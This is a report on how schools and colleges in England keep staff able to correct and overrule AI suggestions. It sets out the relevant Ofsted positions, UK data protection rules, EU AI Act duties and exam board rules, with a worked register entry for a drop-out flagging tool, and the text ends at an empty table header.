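# Correcting and overruling AI suggestions in education: how staff keep the decision and how providers can show it

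## What it means for staff to overrule an AI suggestion

Schools, colleges and training organisations in England use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose marks, identify learners who may be struggling, raise alerts about children at risk of harm, and draft letters and reports. Any such output that staff could act on is an *AI suggestion*. Staff can accept a suggestion, *correct* it by changing part of it, or *overrule* it by rejecting it and making a different decision. Whether they are free to make that choice in practice depends on details that policies seldom specify, such as how long they have to look at the suggestion and what happens in the software after they disagree.

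Suppose a further education college runs an early-warning tool. Every Monday it uses attendance, late coursework and log-ins to the college's online learning site to score each learner's risk of dropping out, and it flags those with the highest scores. One week the list includes a second-year catering student whose attendance has fallen from 94% to 71% since half-term. Her tutor thinks the flag is wrong. He knows that her mother has been in hospital, that she rang in on every day she missed, and that she has agreed new dates with him for her late work. The college's procedure is to follow a flag with a formal attendance meeting and a letter home. The tutor would rather skip both and ring her on Friday.

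If he rejects the flag and no meeting takes place, he has overruled the suggestion. If he keeps her on the list but changes the recorded reason from "disengaged" to "family illness" and replaces the meeting with a phone call, he has corrected it. If he thinks it over and agrees with the flag, that is just as much his decision. The *decision-maker* is the named member of staff who decides after seeing the AI suggestion and answers for the result.

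In this report, as in English inspection, *provider* means the school, college, university or training organisation that educates the learner. The *supplier* is the company that makes or sells the tool. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "provider" for the company that makes the system, which this report calls the supplier.

### What AI tools suggest and what can follow

AI suggestions, such as drop-out flags, differ in what staff receive and in what happens to a learner if staff simply accept them.

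| Kind of AI suggestion | What staff receive | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and feedback | A proposed mark, with comments on the work | A grade on the learner's record, a move to another set, a resit |
| Risk flags | A score or label for likely absence, failure or drop-out | A meeting, a letter home, extra support |
| Safeguarding alerts | A notice that a message, search or comment may point to harm | A conversation with the child, a referral to social care |
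| AI-writing detection | An estimate that software wrote some of a learner's work | A malpractice inquiry, lost marks |
| Summaries | A short version of survey answers, case notes or a meeting | A decision by people who have not read the original |
| Drafts | A letter, report or support plan | A document that goes out under the provider's name |

Schools have been given limits even on AI drafts, which look the most harmless because someone has to send them. Guidance from the Chiltern Learning Trust and the Chartered College of Teaching, working with the Department for Education, allows staff to use AI for a first version of a support plan for a pupil with special educational needs, as Schools Week reported in *DfE guidance suggests using AI to draft SEND support plans*. Staff may not leave AI to decide whether a pupil has such needs. AI also should not write contributions to an education,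 health and care plan, the statutory document for pupils with greater needs, without a significant professional review.

When a summary leaves something out, staff have nothing in front of them to overrule. A wrong flag from the early-warning tool is at least visible, so the tutor can see the name on the list and object, but staff face the same difficulty as with summaries if the tool fails to list a learner who is about to leave.

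Inspectors at Ofsted, which inspects and regulates education and children's social care in England, read the free-text comments that parents and learners leave in inspection surveys, often late in the evening. In July 2026 Ofsted published a record of a tool it was testing to help with this. The tool uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to summarise the comments, group them into themes and pick out possible safeguarding concerns. Ofsted's *Survey Summarisation Tool* lists the risk that the tool may miss a significant comment and that an inspector, relying on the AI to identify what matters, will then give that comment less weight. Early tests had already shown a milder form of this problem. The themes did not always reflect the diversity of the responses, and the team rewrote its instructions to the model.

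Ofsted's answer was to keep people reading the original responses. In the on-site trials planned for summer 2026, a quality assurance inspector was to read the responses before opening the tool. The lead inspector was to have no access to the tool and would read every response as before. The lead inspector's reading is in effect a *blind re-check*, a second judgement by someone who has not seen the AI suggestion. These plans were published before the trials had reported, so they are evidence of how Ofsted thinks such a check should work, not of how well it works. These readings also take up much of the time the tool is meant to save.

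### Ofsted's expectation of April 2024

Two years earlier, the same inspectorate had made the clearest official statement that staff should be able to overrule AI. The government had asked regulators to set out their approach to AI by the end of April 2024, as Booth reported in *Ofsted to explore how AI can help it make ‘better decisions’*. In a policy paper published on 24 April, *Ofsted's approach to artificial intelligence (AI)*, Ofsted (2024) told providers to make sure that staff are "empowered to correct and overrule AI suggestions", and added that "decisions should be made by the user of AI, not the technology". Ofsted also promised that when its own staff use AI, they "will" make the decisions.

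The paper followed the five principles of the AI regulation white paper that the UK government had published in March 2023 for regulators to interpret within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Ofsted turned each principle into an expectation of providers. Under transparency, for example, it expected them to understand the suggestions their AI makes. Under safety, it expected them to be able to identify and correct bias or error. The line about overruling came under contestability and redress. Under accountability and governance, Ofsted expected providers and their staff to have clear roles in monitoring, evaluating, maintaining and using AI.

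Both of these duties end in a person being responsible, but a college can meet one without the other. In the white paper, the UK government defined accountability and governance as effective oversight of AI with "clear lines of accountability". At the college, that means someone can say who decides on drop-out flags, who checks that the tool still works and who deals with the supplier. *Contestability* is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reconsidered. A college may name the catering tutor as decision-maker but give him software in which he cannot clear a flag, or it may let any member of staff clear any flag, so that nobody answers for a flag cleared by mistake.

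Ofsted also put two different things under contestability. One was that staff can overrule AI suggestions. The other was that providers respond properly to concerns and complaints where AI may have caused an error that led to unfair treatment. The tutor overrules a suggestion before the letter goes home, while the student or her mother complains after it has arrived. A good complaints procedure therefore doesn't show that staff can overrule the AI, and the tutor's power to do so is of little use to a student if the tutor made the mistake.

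Ofsted went further than the government on one point. Under Ofsted's wording, the AI only makes suggestions and the user decides. In its white paper, the government said that users and other affected people should be able, where appropriate, to contest "an AI decision or outcome" that is harmful or creates a material risk of harm. That wording allows an AI to make the decision and people to object afterwards.

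The government issued the principles on a non-statutory basis and stated that they would create no new rights or routes to redress at that stage. Ofsted said that it would not inspect the quality of AI tools and would consider a provider's use of AI by its effect on the criteria it already inspected. A college that ignored the sentence about overruling would not have broken any rule by doing so, but it would have had more difficulty explaining its actions if an incorrect AI flag had harmed a learner.

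### What happened to the sentence

On 27 June 2025 Ofsted published a new statement, *How Ofsted looks at AI during inspection and regulation* (2025). Ofsted wrote that the statement "builds on the position set out in our policy", meaning the 2024 paper, but did not repeat the paper's sentence about overruling. Ofsted updated the statement on 21 October 2025 without changing the body text, and withdrew the 2024 paper. *Ofsted’s View on The Use of AI* (Forbes Solicitors, 2025) dates the withdrawal to that October and describes the statement as the paper's replacement.

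The current guidance for providers does not include, in any wording, the expectation that staff be empowered to correct and overrule AI suggestions. Ofsted now writes that it does not expect providers to use AI in a certain way, or at all, and that it lacks the evidence to define good use. Its inspectors ask whether the provider has made "sensible decisions". Since September 2026, inspectors who come across AI in a school also record the checks that leaders have put on it, according to the inspectors' operating guide that Hedlund quotes in *Ofsted Inspections and AI*.

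It is unclear whether Ofsted has dropped the expectation or only the sentence that stated it. The expectation may remain, because Ofsted still describes its statement as building on the earlier policy, and a provider whose staff could not reject a wrong flag would struggle to show that it had made sensible decisions about the tool. But Ofsted has withdrawn that policy, gave no reason in its note of the change, and chose not to carry over the sentence, which was the plainest in the policy. It is safer to treat the sentence as a good description of what Ofsted wanted in 2024 than as a current requirement that a provider can cite. An AI policy written in 2024 that quotes it as a current requirement needs changing.

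Ofsted's promise about its own staff sets no expectation for colleges, whatever its wording. When Ofsted withdrew the paper, it published a new page, *Ofsted's use of AI*, on using AI lawfully, ethically and responsibly in its own work. The record for its survey tool gives some idea of the practice. Ofsted does not use the word "overrule" there, but inspectors review and edit the tool's text, save only the parts they judge appropriate, and make the judgements themselves.

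The loss of a single sentence matters more because schools don't have plenty of other guidance. In September 2026, the Commons Education Select Committee heard that school leaders were struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI (Tes, *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance*, 2026). UK data protection law gives firmer guidance on decisions with serious effects on a learner. It includes a test of *meaningful human involvement*, which is whether a person took real part in a decision or only passed on the machine's result.

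### Four conditions for real authority

Ofsted never defined "empowered". A college could claim to meet the word with one line in a staff handbook. To tell whether the catering tutor has any real authority over the flag, it helps to break the word into four conditions. They are a working test, not a legal one:

1. The decision-maker knows that an AI tool made a suggestion.
2. The decision-maker has the knowledge and the time to judge it.
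3. The decision-maker has the power to change it.
4. The change takes effect.

The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI*, written for public services, come close to this. People responsible for a service should be able to understand AI outputs, challenge them, and override them where necessary. A tutor could do all of that on his own screen and the letter could still go out, so the list needs its last item.

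To overrule an AI suggestion, staff need to know that there was one. If the AI's list reaches the tutor as an email from the attendance office, headed "students of concern", he may well take it for the view of a colleague who has spoken to the students. He can still object, but he will not think to ask what data went into the score.

He knows a lot about the student but perhaps nothing about the reasons for the flag. If his screen shows only "high risk", he cannot tell whether the score comes from the absences he can explain or from something he has missed, such as failed work in another department. This matters because he could be mistaken. A student with a seriously ill parent may indeed be about to leave, and data from all her courses may show something he doesn't see when he teaches her two afternoons a week. He needs to be able to investigate properly before he agrees or disagrees with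 the flag. He also needs enough time. He can ring people to find out more if he gets six flags on a Monday, but he will probably accept them all if he gets sixty.

A tutor's power to overrule an AI suggestion depends partly on the software and partly on the workplace. The tool may let him comment on a flag but not clear it. Or he may have to write a justification to his manager to clear the flag, while accepting it takes one click. A tutor in his first year may then accept the flag because that is less trouble.

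Clearing a flag only records the tutor's disagreement if the college still acts on the software's output. This happens when the tutor clears the flag at ten in the morning but the system sent the letter at six. It also happens when the software recalculates the following Monday from the same attendance figures and flags the student again, or when the head of department works from a copy of the list made before the tutor changed it.

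Staff can still let errors through when a college meets all four conditions. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which is called *automation bias*. Counting how often staff disagree does not reveal it. Suppose the tool produces 200 flags in a term, 20 of them wrong, and tutors correct or overrule 10, only 4 of which were wrong. The *override rate*, the share of all suggestions that staff correct or overrule, is 5%. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong suggestions that they correct or overrule, is 20%. The other six flags they changed or removed were right, and belonged to learners who needed attention. The college can work out the override rate from the software's log, but it can work out the catch rate only if it knows which flags were wrong. That takes either blind re-checks or *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes placed among the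 suggestions to test whether reviewers notice them.

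## The laws and exam rules that require a human decision

Ofsted's 2024 sentence about overruling AI was never legally binding, but other rules are, and they differ in how much of a decision a person has to make. Under UK data protection law, a college can let software take many decisions about learners, as long as a person will reconsider them on request. The EU AI Act requires a trained overseer who can override the software. Exam rules in England are the strictest, because they don't allow AI to be the only marker of work that counts towards a qualification.

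### Automated decisions in UK law

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main UK law on personal data, used to ban decisions that software took alone if they had serious effects on a person, unless the person's consent, a contract or another law allowed them. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). The new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A college that receives a complaint about an automated admissions decision from autumn 2025 must therefore answer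 it under the old Article 22.

The ICO's guidance on the new articles is still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and its *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The older guidance stays available until then (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). In mid-November 2026, the ICO still described the code as forthcoming in its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). For now, the articles bind providers, and the draft is the best evidence of how the ICO will apply them.

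The articles apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and nobody has taken a meaningful part in it. The ICO's draft chapter on these tests, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026; "ADM" is automated decision-making), gives "decision" a broad meaning that covers a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. Software that only applies a simple rule that people chose does not make a decision of its own. On that reasoning, if a sixth form's software turns away everyone without a grade 6 in maths, the sixth form made the decision when it chose the rule. If the software instead uses past students' records to predict which applicants will finish the course, it is making a decision about each applicant.

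A decision is *significant* if it has a legal effect on the person or an effect of similar weight. The ICO tells organisations that are unsure to consider, among other things, the effect on access to education, and it gives "awarding grades" and "personalised learning" as examples. Personalised learning could include any program that chooses a pupil's next exercise, but the ICO says only that such decisions may be significant. Keeping a pupil on easier work for a year presumably matters more than offering her ten extra questions on fractions. Schools have reason to be cautious, because the ICO warns that a decision with little effect on most people can be significant for children. An organisation that makes decisions in bulk should apply the safeguards to everyone if it cannot confidently identify the people those decisions will seriously affect.

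### When human involvement is meaningful

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful". For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a "reject" button that nobody ever pressed might be enough to keep a decision out of that category. Parliament set a different test for everyone else, which suggests that "meaningful" involvement requires more than a chance to say no.

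In its draft, the ICO expects the person involved to:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and other factors behind it

Staff should check every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

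In summer 2020, after the government cancelled exams in England, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to set most A-level grades from teachers' rankings of their students and each school's past results. The government abandoned those grades within days. Under the ICO's current draft, the teachers' rankings would look like data entry, because the teachers could not change the grade the model produced.

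The ICO gives an example close to the catering student's case. An employer's clocking-in system flags that a worker has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement. A tutor does much the same when he opens the attendance record behind a drop-out flag, considers what he knows about the student's mother and then decides whether to send the letter. The ICO requires this involvement before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change the recommendation, so it would come too late if the letter had already gone.

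Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision relied on *profiling*, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their performance or behaviour. A drop-out score is profiling. The ICO is concerned that profiles are often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge, so the tutor's involvement is harder to defend if he can see only the label "high risk".

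The ICO's criteria do not mention workload. An overloaded tutor could have the training, the authority and access to the data, and still approve every flag after a glance. It would be hard to call that the active involvement the ICO also requires, but the draft sets no minimum review time or maximum number of cases. It also does not require tests of whether reviewers notice errors, which people often miss. Article 22D allows ministers to settle some of these questions through regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, such as by specifying whether a particular kind of review counts as meaningful.

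In October 2026 the ICO applied the same test to AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. Organisations must look at the whole sequence, and a person who steps in at only one stage may not have been meaningfully involved in the outcome, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). For example, if an agent picks out a learner, chooses a formal warning and drafts the letter, a tutor who only improves the wording has taken no part in the decision to warn the learner.

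### Health, ethnicity and other sensitive data

Schools and colleges hold a lot of *special category data*, which is personal data that the law gives extra protection, such as data about health, ethnicity and religion. An absence recorded as illness is health data, as is a diagnosis in a support plan. Article 22B bars solely automated significant decisions based even partly on such data, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly agreed to the provider using all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest.

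The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), another draft chapter, says that the stricter rule applies even to a small amount of such data, and to data that the software has inferred. Inferences count if the organisation intends to infer something about, say, health, or to treat someone differently because of the inference. The rule therefore doesn't cover a tool that only counts missed days, but it does apply if the college sets the tool up to label learners "possible anxiety", even when the label is wrong.

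State schools and colleges will find these conditions hard to meet. They can seldom rely on consent, because people may feel unable to refuse a public authority, as the ICO's draft *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) explains. A school could argue that a statutory power authorises the decision. The ICO accepts that such a power need not mention automation, but the school would have to show that automation was the most reasonable and proportionate way to use the power, and identify a substantial public interest. For most schools, it will be simpler for a member of staff to decide.

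Even without sensitive data, a provider needs a lawful basis for using personal data in this way. For a public authority, this is likely to be its public task, and the automation must be necessary for that task. Speed and consistency do not make it necessary on their own. No provider can rely on "recognised legitimate interest", which covers a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, for these decisions. An independent training company therefore cannot use it for automated safeguarding decisions, even though safeguarding vulnerable people is on that list.

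### The safeguards, and who does not get them

When software alone makes a significant decision about a learner, Article 22C gives her four safeguards. The provider must give her information about the decision and enable her to put her side, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also in draft, a general privacy notice does not meet the duty to inform. The provider must explain how it reached the decision about that particular learner, and should say which factors contributed and whether they included profiling. It must act on a challenge within one month, or three if the request is complex.

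The ICO distinguishes human *involvement* from human *intervention*. Involvement happens while the provider is making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the special rules do not apply. Intervention is a review that the learner can demand after a fully automated decision. The reviewer needs the authority to change the result, access to the data the system used and a willingness to consider new evidence from the learner. The ICO also expects organisations to monitor these reviews, since frequent reversals may mean the system is performing badly.

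If a tutor took a meaningful part in a decision, the learner gets none of the four safeguards under Article 22C, so she has no right under that article to an explanation or a second look. She keeps her general data protection rights, such as the right to a copy of her data, and can use the provider's complaints procedure. Avoiding the Article 22C safeguards gives providers a reason to claim human involvement even where it was minimal, so the ICO's advice to record how the person was involved is important. A college that has only a policy naming the tutor will find it hard to prove that he did more than click to accept the AI's suggestion.

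### What the EU AI Act requires

Most English providers are outside the EU AI Act. The Act covers organisations in the EU, and those elsewhere if people in the EU use their AI system's output, so it could apply to an English university that uses AI to rank applicants for a campus in Paris. It may also affect other English providers indirectly, because a supplier that sells in England and the EU may well build one product for both.

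The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education, covering software intended to:

- determine admission or assign people to institutions
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a person learns next
- assess the level of education that someone will receive or be able to access
- monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests

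A school that turns a general chatbot into a marking tool can take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, because the school has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. This can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, or checks past human decisions for unusual patterns. The Act's introductory text gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern. Preparatory tasks can also qualify, such as indexing or translating application forms before staff assess them. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so software that scores applicants on their likely success is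 not exempt, even if its supplier describes the score as preparation for a human decision.

Article 14 governs what the supplier builds. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to:

- decide not to use the system in a particular case
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

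Article 14 is much more specific than the UK articles, but it does not require a person to approve each output. A system could comply with it while running for weeks without anyone intervening.

Article 26 governs the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the "deployer". In education this is normally the school, college or university. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, tell the supplier about risks, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is unsafe. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, but six months of logs would not cover an October mark that a learner challenges the following June. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

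Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how human oversight will work and what will happen if something goes wrong. Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the AI's role in it and of its main elements. This right applies even if a human made the decision, provided that the organisation based it on a high-risk system's output, it has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

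These high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that it also clarified a grace period for some systems already on the market, so some older tools may be exempt for longer. The ban on using AI to infer emotions in schools and colleges, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025, and human review of the results does not make the practice lawful.

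Providers in the EU are still subject to the EU's Article 22, which bans most solely automated decisions with serious effects. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber has appealed. The law firm calls the UK's rules more permissive but warns that Uber's process might still have been illegal there. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A college in Dublin could face the same argument over a drop-out score that its tutors nearly always follow.

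### Exam rules in England

Ofqual regulates the organisations that award GCSEs, A-levels and many vocational qualifications. In its approach to AI, published in April 2024, it ruled out AI as the sole marker of students' work. It was concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency, and its rules call for human judgement in marking. The word "sole" leaves room for AI alongside a human marker, for instance to pick out marks that need a second look, but doesn't specify how much the human has to do when the AI has already proposed a mark.

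The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) represents the largest exam boards, and schools and colleges that offer those boards' qualifications agree to follow its rules. Its guidance on AI, revised in 2025, allows teachers to use AI to help mark coursework but not as the sole marker. The teacher must review all of the work and decide the mark, whatever the AI suggests, and remains responsible for that mark. JCQ updates its rules regularly, so an exams officer should check the current academic year's edition before staff use a marking tool.

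The JCQ rule is stricter than the ICO's test because the teacher has to make the judgement again from the work itself. Reading the AI's comments and finding them sensible would not be enough. But the rule doesn't stop a teacher from seeing the AI's mark before reading the work. If the screen shows 14 out of 20, she may be more likely to give 14 than she would have been otherwise, and nobody could tell this from the final mark.

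These rules cover work that counts towards the qualification. They do not prevent a school from using AI alone to mark a practice essay. Practice work may still matter later, because a mock exam mark can influence a predicted grade and, through it, a university offer.

### The public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities, including state schools, colleges and most universities, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Having a person make the final decision does not meet this duty. In 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty by not making reasonable efforts to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An officer always checked a match before acting, but the court did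 not accept this as enough, and the force could not rely on its supplier's commercial secrecy as an excuse. A college would be in a similar position if it left tutors to catch unfair flags and never asked whether the tool flagged disabled learners more often.

### Four uses under all the rules

A provider can face different requirements for different tools. The table assumes a state-funded provider in England. The EU column shows what would apply from 2 December 2027 if the Act covered that use.

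| Use | UK data protection law | EU AI Act | Exam rules in England | Equality duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice-quiz feedback | Usually not significant. It may be if the results decide what the learner studies for a long period. | Probably high-risk if the tool evaluates learning, even for a low-stakes quiz. A narrow procedural tool may be exempt if it does no profiling. | None, if the quiz does not count towards a qualification. | Check that feedback works for disabled learners and those still learning English. |
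| Coursework mark | Significant. A teacher who reads the work and sets the mark provides meaningful involvement. | High-risk, because the tool evaluates learning outcomes. | AI may not be the sole marker. The teacher reviews all the work and decides the mark. | Compare AI and teacher marks for different groups. |
| Admissions ranking | Significant. Applicants whom staff never look at have had no human involvement. | High-risk. Scoring applicants is profiling, so the preparatory exemption is closed. | None on the ranking itself. | Compare offer rates, and check what data the ranking uses. |
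| Drop-out flag | Depends on what follows. An offer of help may not be significant, while removal from a course is. Illness data brings in the stricter rule. | Unclear. Annex III does not name drop-out prediction, but a flag that steers learning may fall within it. | None. | Check whether illness or caring duties lead to more flags for some groups. |

A provider can easily misjudge how much human involvement there is when software ranks applicants. Suppose a college has 400 applicants for 60 places on a popular course, and staff carefully read the 100 applications that the software ranked highest, perhaps reordering them and rejecting some. The other 300 applicants are rejected without anyone considering their applications, and under Article 22C the college owes each of them the safeguards. If the ranking used health data, the college may have had no right to reject them that way. Schools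 that admit pupils under the School Admissions Code have even less freedom, because they must rank applicants by criteria that they have published in advance.

### Where the rules disagree or leave a gap

UK and EU law give applicants different rights when a person has taken a real part in the decision. Suppose a university in Leeds and another in Lyon each reject an applicant after staff consider an AI ranking alongside her full application. In Leeds, the human involvement takes the decision outside Article 22C, so that article gives her no right to an explanation. In Lyon, from December 2027, she could ask under Article 86 what part the AI had played if she considered that the decision had harmed her fundamental rights. A provider in England can choose to give the same explanation, and it will need the information anyway if she complains.

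The EU Act classifies software by its purpose, while UK law applies according to the effect on the person. A quiz program can therefore be high-risk under the EU Act even if the results matter little. In the UK, the same program may be covered in one class but not in another, depending on what the teacher does with the results. UK schools avoid paperwork on trivial uses, but they have to notice when a use stops being trivial. A supplier's assurance that its product is "not high-risk" under EU law therefore doesn't establish whether the UK rules cover a school's use of it.

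Ofqual does not regulate degrees, and JCQ's rules do not cover them, so neither body prevents a university from letting AI alone mark a dissertation, though the university's own regulations might. Data protection law would still require the safeguards, because a degree mark is clearly significant. AI-writing detection does not fit neatly under Annex III, which covers the detection of prohibited behaviour "during tests". That wording fits software that watches a student in an online exam better than software that checks an essay she wrote at home, although an accusation of cheating can damage her just as badly in either case.

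None of these rules deals well with a learner who needs help but whom the tool does not flag. Her "low risk" score may count as a decision under the ICO's broad definition, and going without help could affect her seriously. But she and her tutor probably will not know there is a result to challenge. A provider that wants to find such learners has to look for them itself, for example by asking tutors to review a sample of learners the tool did not flag.

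## Listing AI uses and naming who decides

A provider cannot work out which rules apply to it until it knows where its staff use AI. Managers approved the purchase of some of that AI, but the rest came through software updates and staff's own phones, and the finance office has no record of it. The provider therefore needs a register with one entry for each use of AI, recording what the tool suggests, what happens as a result and who decides. No rule in England requires a register in this form. But *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), the Department for Education's toolkit for leaders, says the government's digital standards already call for schools and colleges to keep up-to-date registers of their technology. Providers can add their AI uses to these registers.

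### Finding every use

The easiest place to start is the software the provider already pays for. The IT lead can list every system that holds learners' data or produces documents about them, and ask each supplier which AI features are switched on, because suppliers add these features to products that a college bought years earlier. The National Governance Association's *AI in schools and trusts* (2026), a toolkit for governors and trustees, points out that Microsoft's Copilot often works inside Microsoft programs that staff already know. The IT lead should also ask the tutors and office staff who use each system every day, since they may be using AI features that IT has not noticed, such as a "summarise this learner" button.

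Staff's personal AI accounts are harder to find. The National Governance Association warns that staff may be tempted to use them where the school does not provide AI. Ofsted's *'The biggest risk is doing nothing'* (2025) reports that half of the teachers who answered a government survey used generative AI, which produces text or images. If a college asks its staff and hears of no private use, it probably asked the wrong question. "What did you last use AI for, and what did you paste into it?" is more likely to get a useful answer than "Do you follow the AI policy?", which encourages staff to say yes.

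Leaders can promise not to punish people for answering honestly, but they should not promise to keep every answer confidential. A tutor who pasted a safeguarding note into a free chatbot may have caused a data breach that the college has to report to the ICO within 72 hours of learning about it.

The list will go out of date, so someone has to repeat the search. One academy trust that Ofsted interviewed tracked the use of individual AI tools and surveyed students and teachers twice a year. Network logs also help, although they don't cover AI use on a tutor's phone. The Department for Education offers leaders an audit tool for assessing their current position on strategy, policies, staff training, curriculum, student use and procurement. It is a reasonable starting point, but a college could complete all six headings and still miss individual AI features, such as the "summarise" button.

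### Recording and ranking the uses

Each entry in the register should describe one use of a tool, because a tool can have several. A school office might use the same chatbot to draft the newsletter and letters about suspensions. If the register has only one line for "chatbot", the suspension letters will look as harmless as the newsletter.

For each use, the provider writes down what the AI suggests, who acts on it and what happens to the learner next. It then ranks the uses by how much harm a wrong result could do and how easily staff could reverse it. It makes more sense to rank by harm first, and use reversibility to order uses that could do similar harm, than to score both from 1 to 3 and add the scores. A wrong coursework mark can do serious harm but is easy to correct if a teacher notices it in time, so it might score 3 for harm and 1 for difficulty of reversal. A wrong date in a newsletter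 does little harm, but the school cannot take the newsletter back, so it might score 1 and 3. Adding the scores would rank the two equally, even though the wrong mark could do more harm.

Decisions also become harder to reverse over time. A teacher can correct a coursework mark in a minute, but correcting it is difficult once the school has sent its marks to the exam board. A college can reconsider a rejected applicant while the course still has places. The register should therefore give the date or event after which a correction is hard.

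Some uses belong at the top of the list however accurate the tool is. The Department for Education tells leaders that a person should review any AI decision that could harm a student's outcomes, such as a final mark or a refused admission. Safeguarding alerts belong there too, because a school may be unable to repair the harm if the tool misses a child's message about abuse.

### A completed register entry

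The entry below is for the early-warning tool at the catering student's college. The college and the names are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Weekly flags for learners at risk of dropping out |
| Tool | Early-warning module in the learner records system, in use since September 2025 |
| Learners affected | 1,900 full-time learners aged 16 to 19 |
| Data used | Attendance, late coursework and log-ins to the online learning site. No reasons for absence. |
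| AI suggestion | A risk score for every learner and a flag for the highest scores, each Monday |
| What the decision-maker sees | The score, the figures behind it and the change since last month |
| What follows if the tutor agrees | A formal attendance meeting and a letter home |
| What follows if nobody acts | No letter goes out. After three working days the flag passes to the head of department. |
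| Harm if a flag is wrong | Upset to the family, and a formal record that may count against the learner later |
| Harm if the tool misses someone | The learner leaves without anyone offering help |
| How easily staff can reverse it | Fully, before the letter goes. Afterwards the college can withdraw the letter and correct the record. It can seldom bring back a learner who has left. |
| Rank | High, mainly because of learners the tool may miss |
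| Decision-maker | The learner's personal tutor, named on the tutor list. For second-year catering: Martin Pike. |
| Stand-in | Joanne Reid, head of catering |
| What the decision-maker can change | Clear the flag, change the reason, or replace the meeting with a call. No approval needed. |
| Time allowed | Ten minutes a flag, with an hour set aside on Mondays |
| Who answers for the tool | Helen Marsh, vice-principal |
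| Who can pause it | Helen Marsh, or the IT manager if she is away, on the same day |
| Next review | January 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes the tool |

A college might easily leave out the row for what happens if nobody acts. If the system sends the letter unless a tutor objects, the software's suggestion takes effect without a decision by Martin Pike, the named decision-maker, whenever he is ill or too busy to look.

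The entry names a person as well as a role. "Personal tutor" alone doesn't tell a parent who to ask for, and it can hide the fact that a group has had no tutor for months. Linking the role to the tutor list keeps the name current, so nobody has to edit the register each time a tutor leaves. The provider can then use the entry to work out which legal and exam rules apply.

### How responsibility is divided

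The Department for Education's policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023, updated August 2025) lets schools and colleges choose how to use generative AI, provided that they meet their legal duties. In its plain-language guide, *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2025), the department tells teachers to use their professional judgement and check what AI produces, because "the final responsibility always rests with them and their school or college".

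That sentence rules out blaming the software, but it makes two parties responsible without dividing the work between them. The policy paper also covers only generative AI, which a tool that calculates a risk score from attendance figures may not use. A college therefore cannot rely on the paper to settle who is responsible for a drop-out flag. The table gives a workable division for any AI tool.

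| Who | What they answer for | What they can delegate | What they cannot delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
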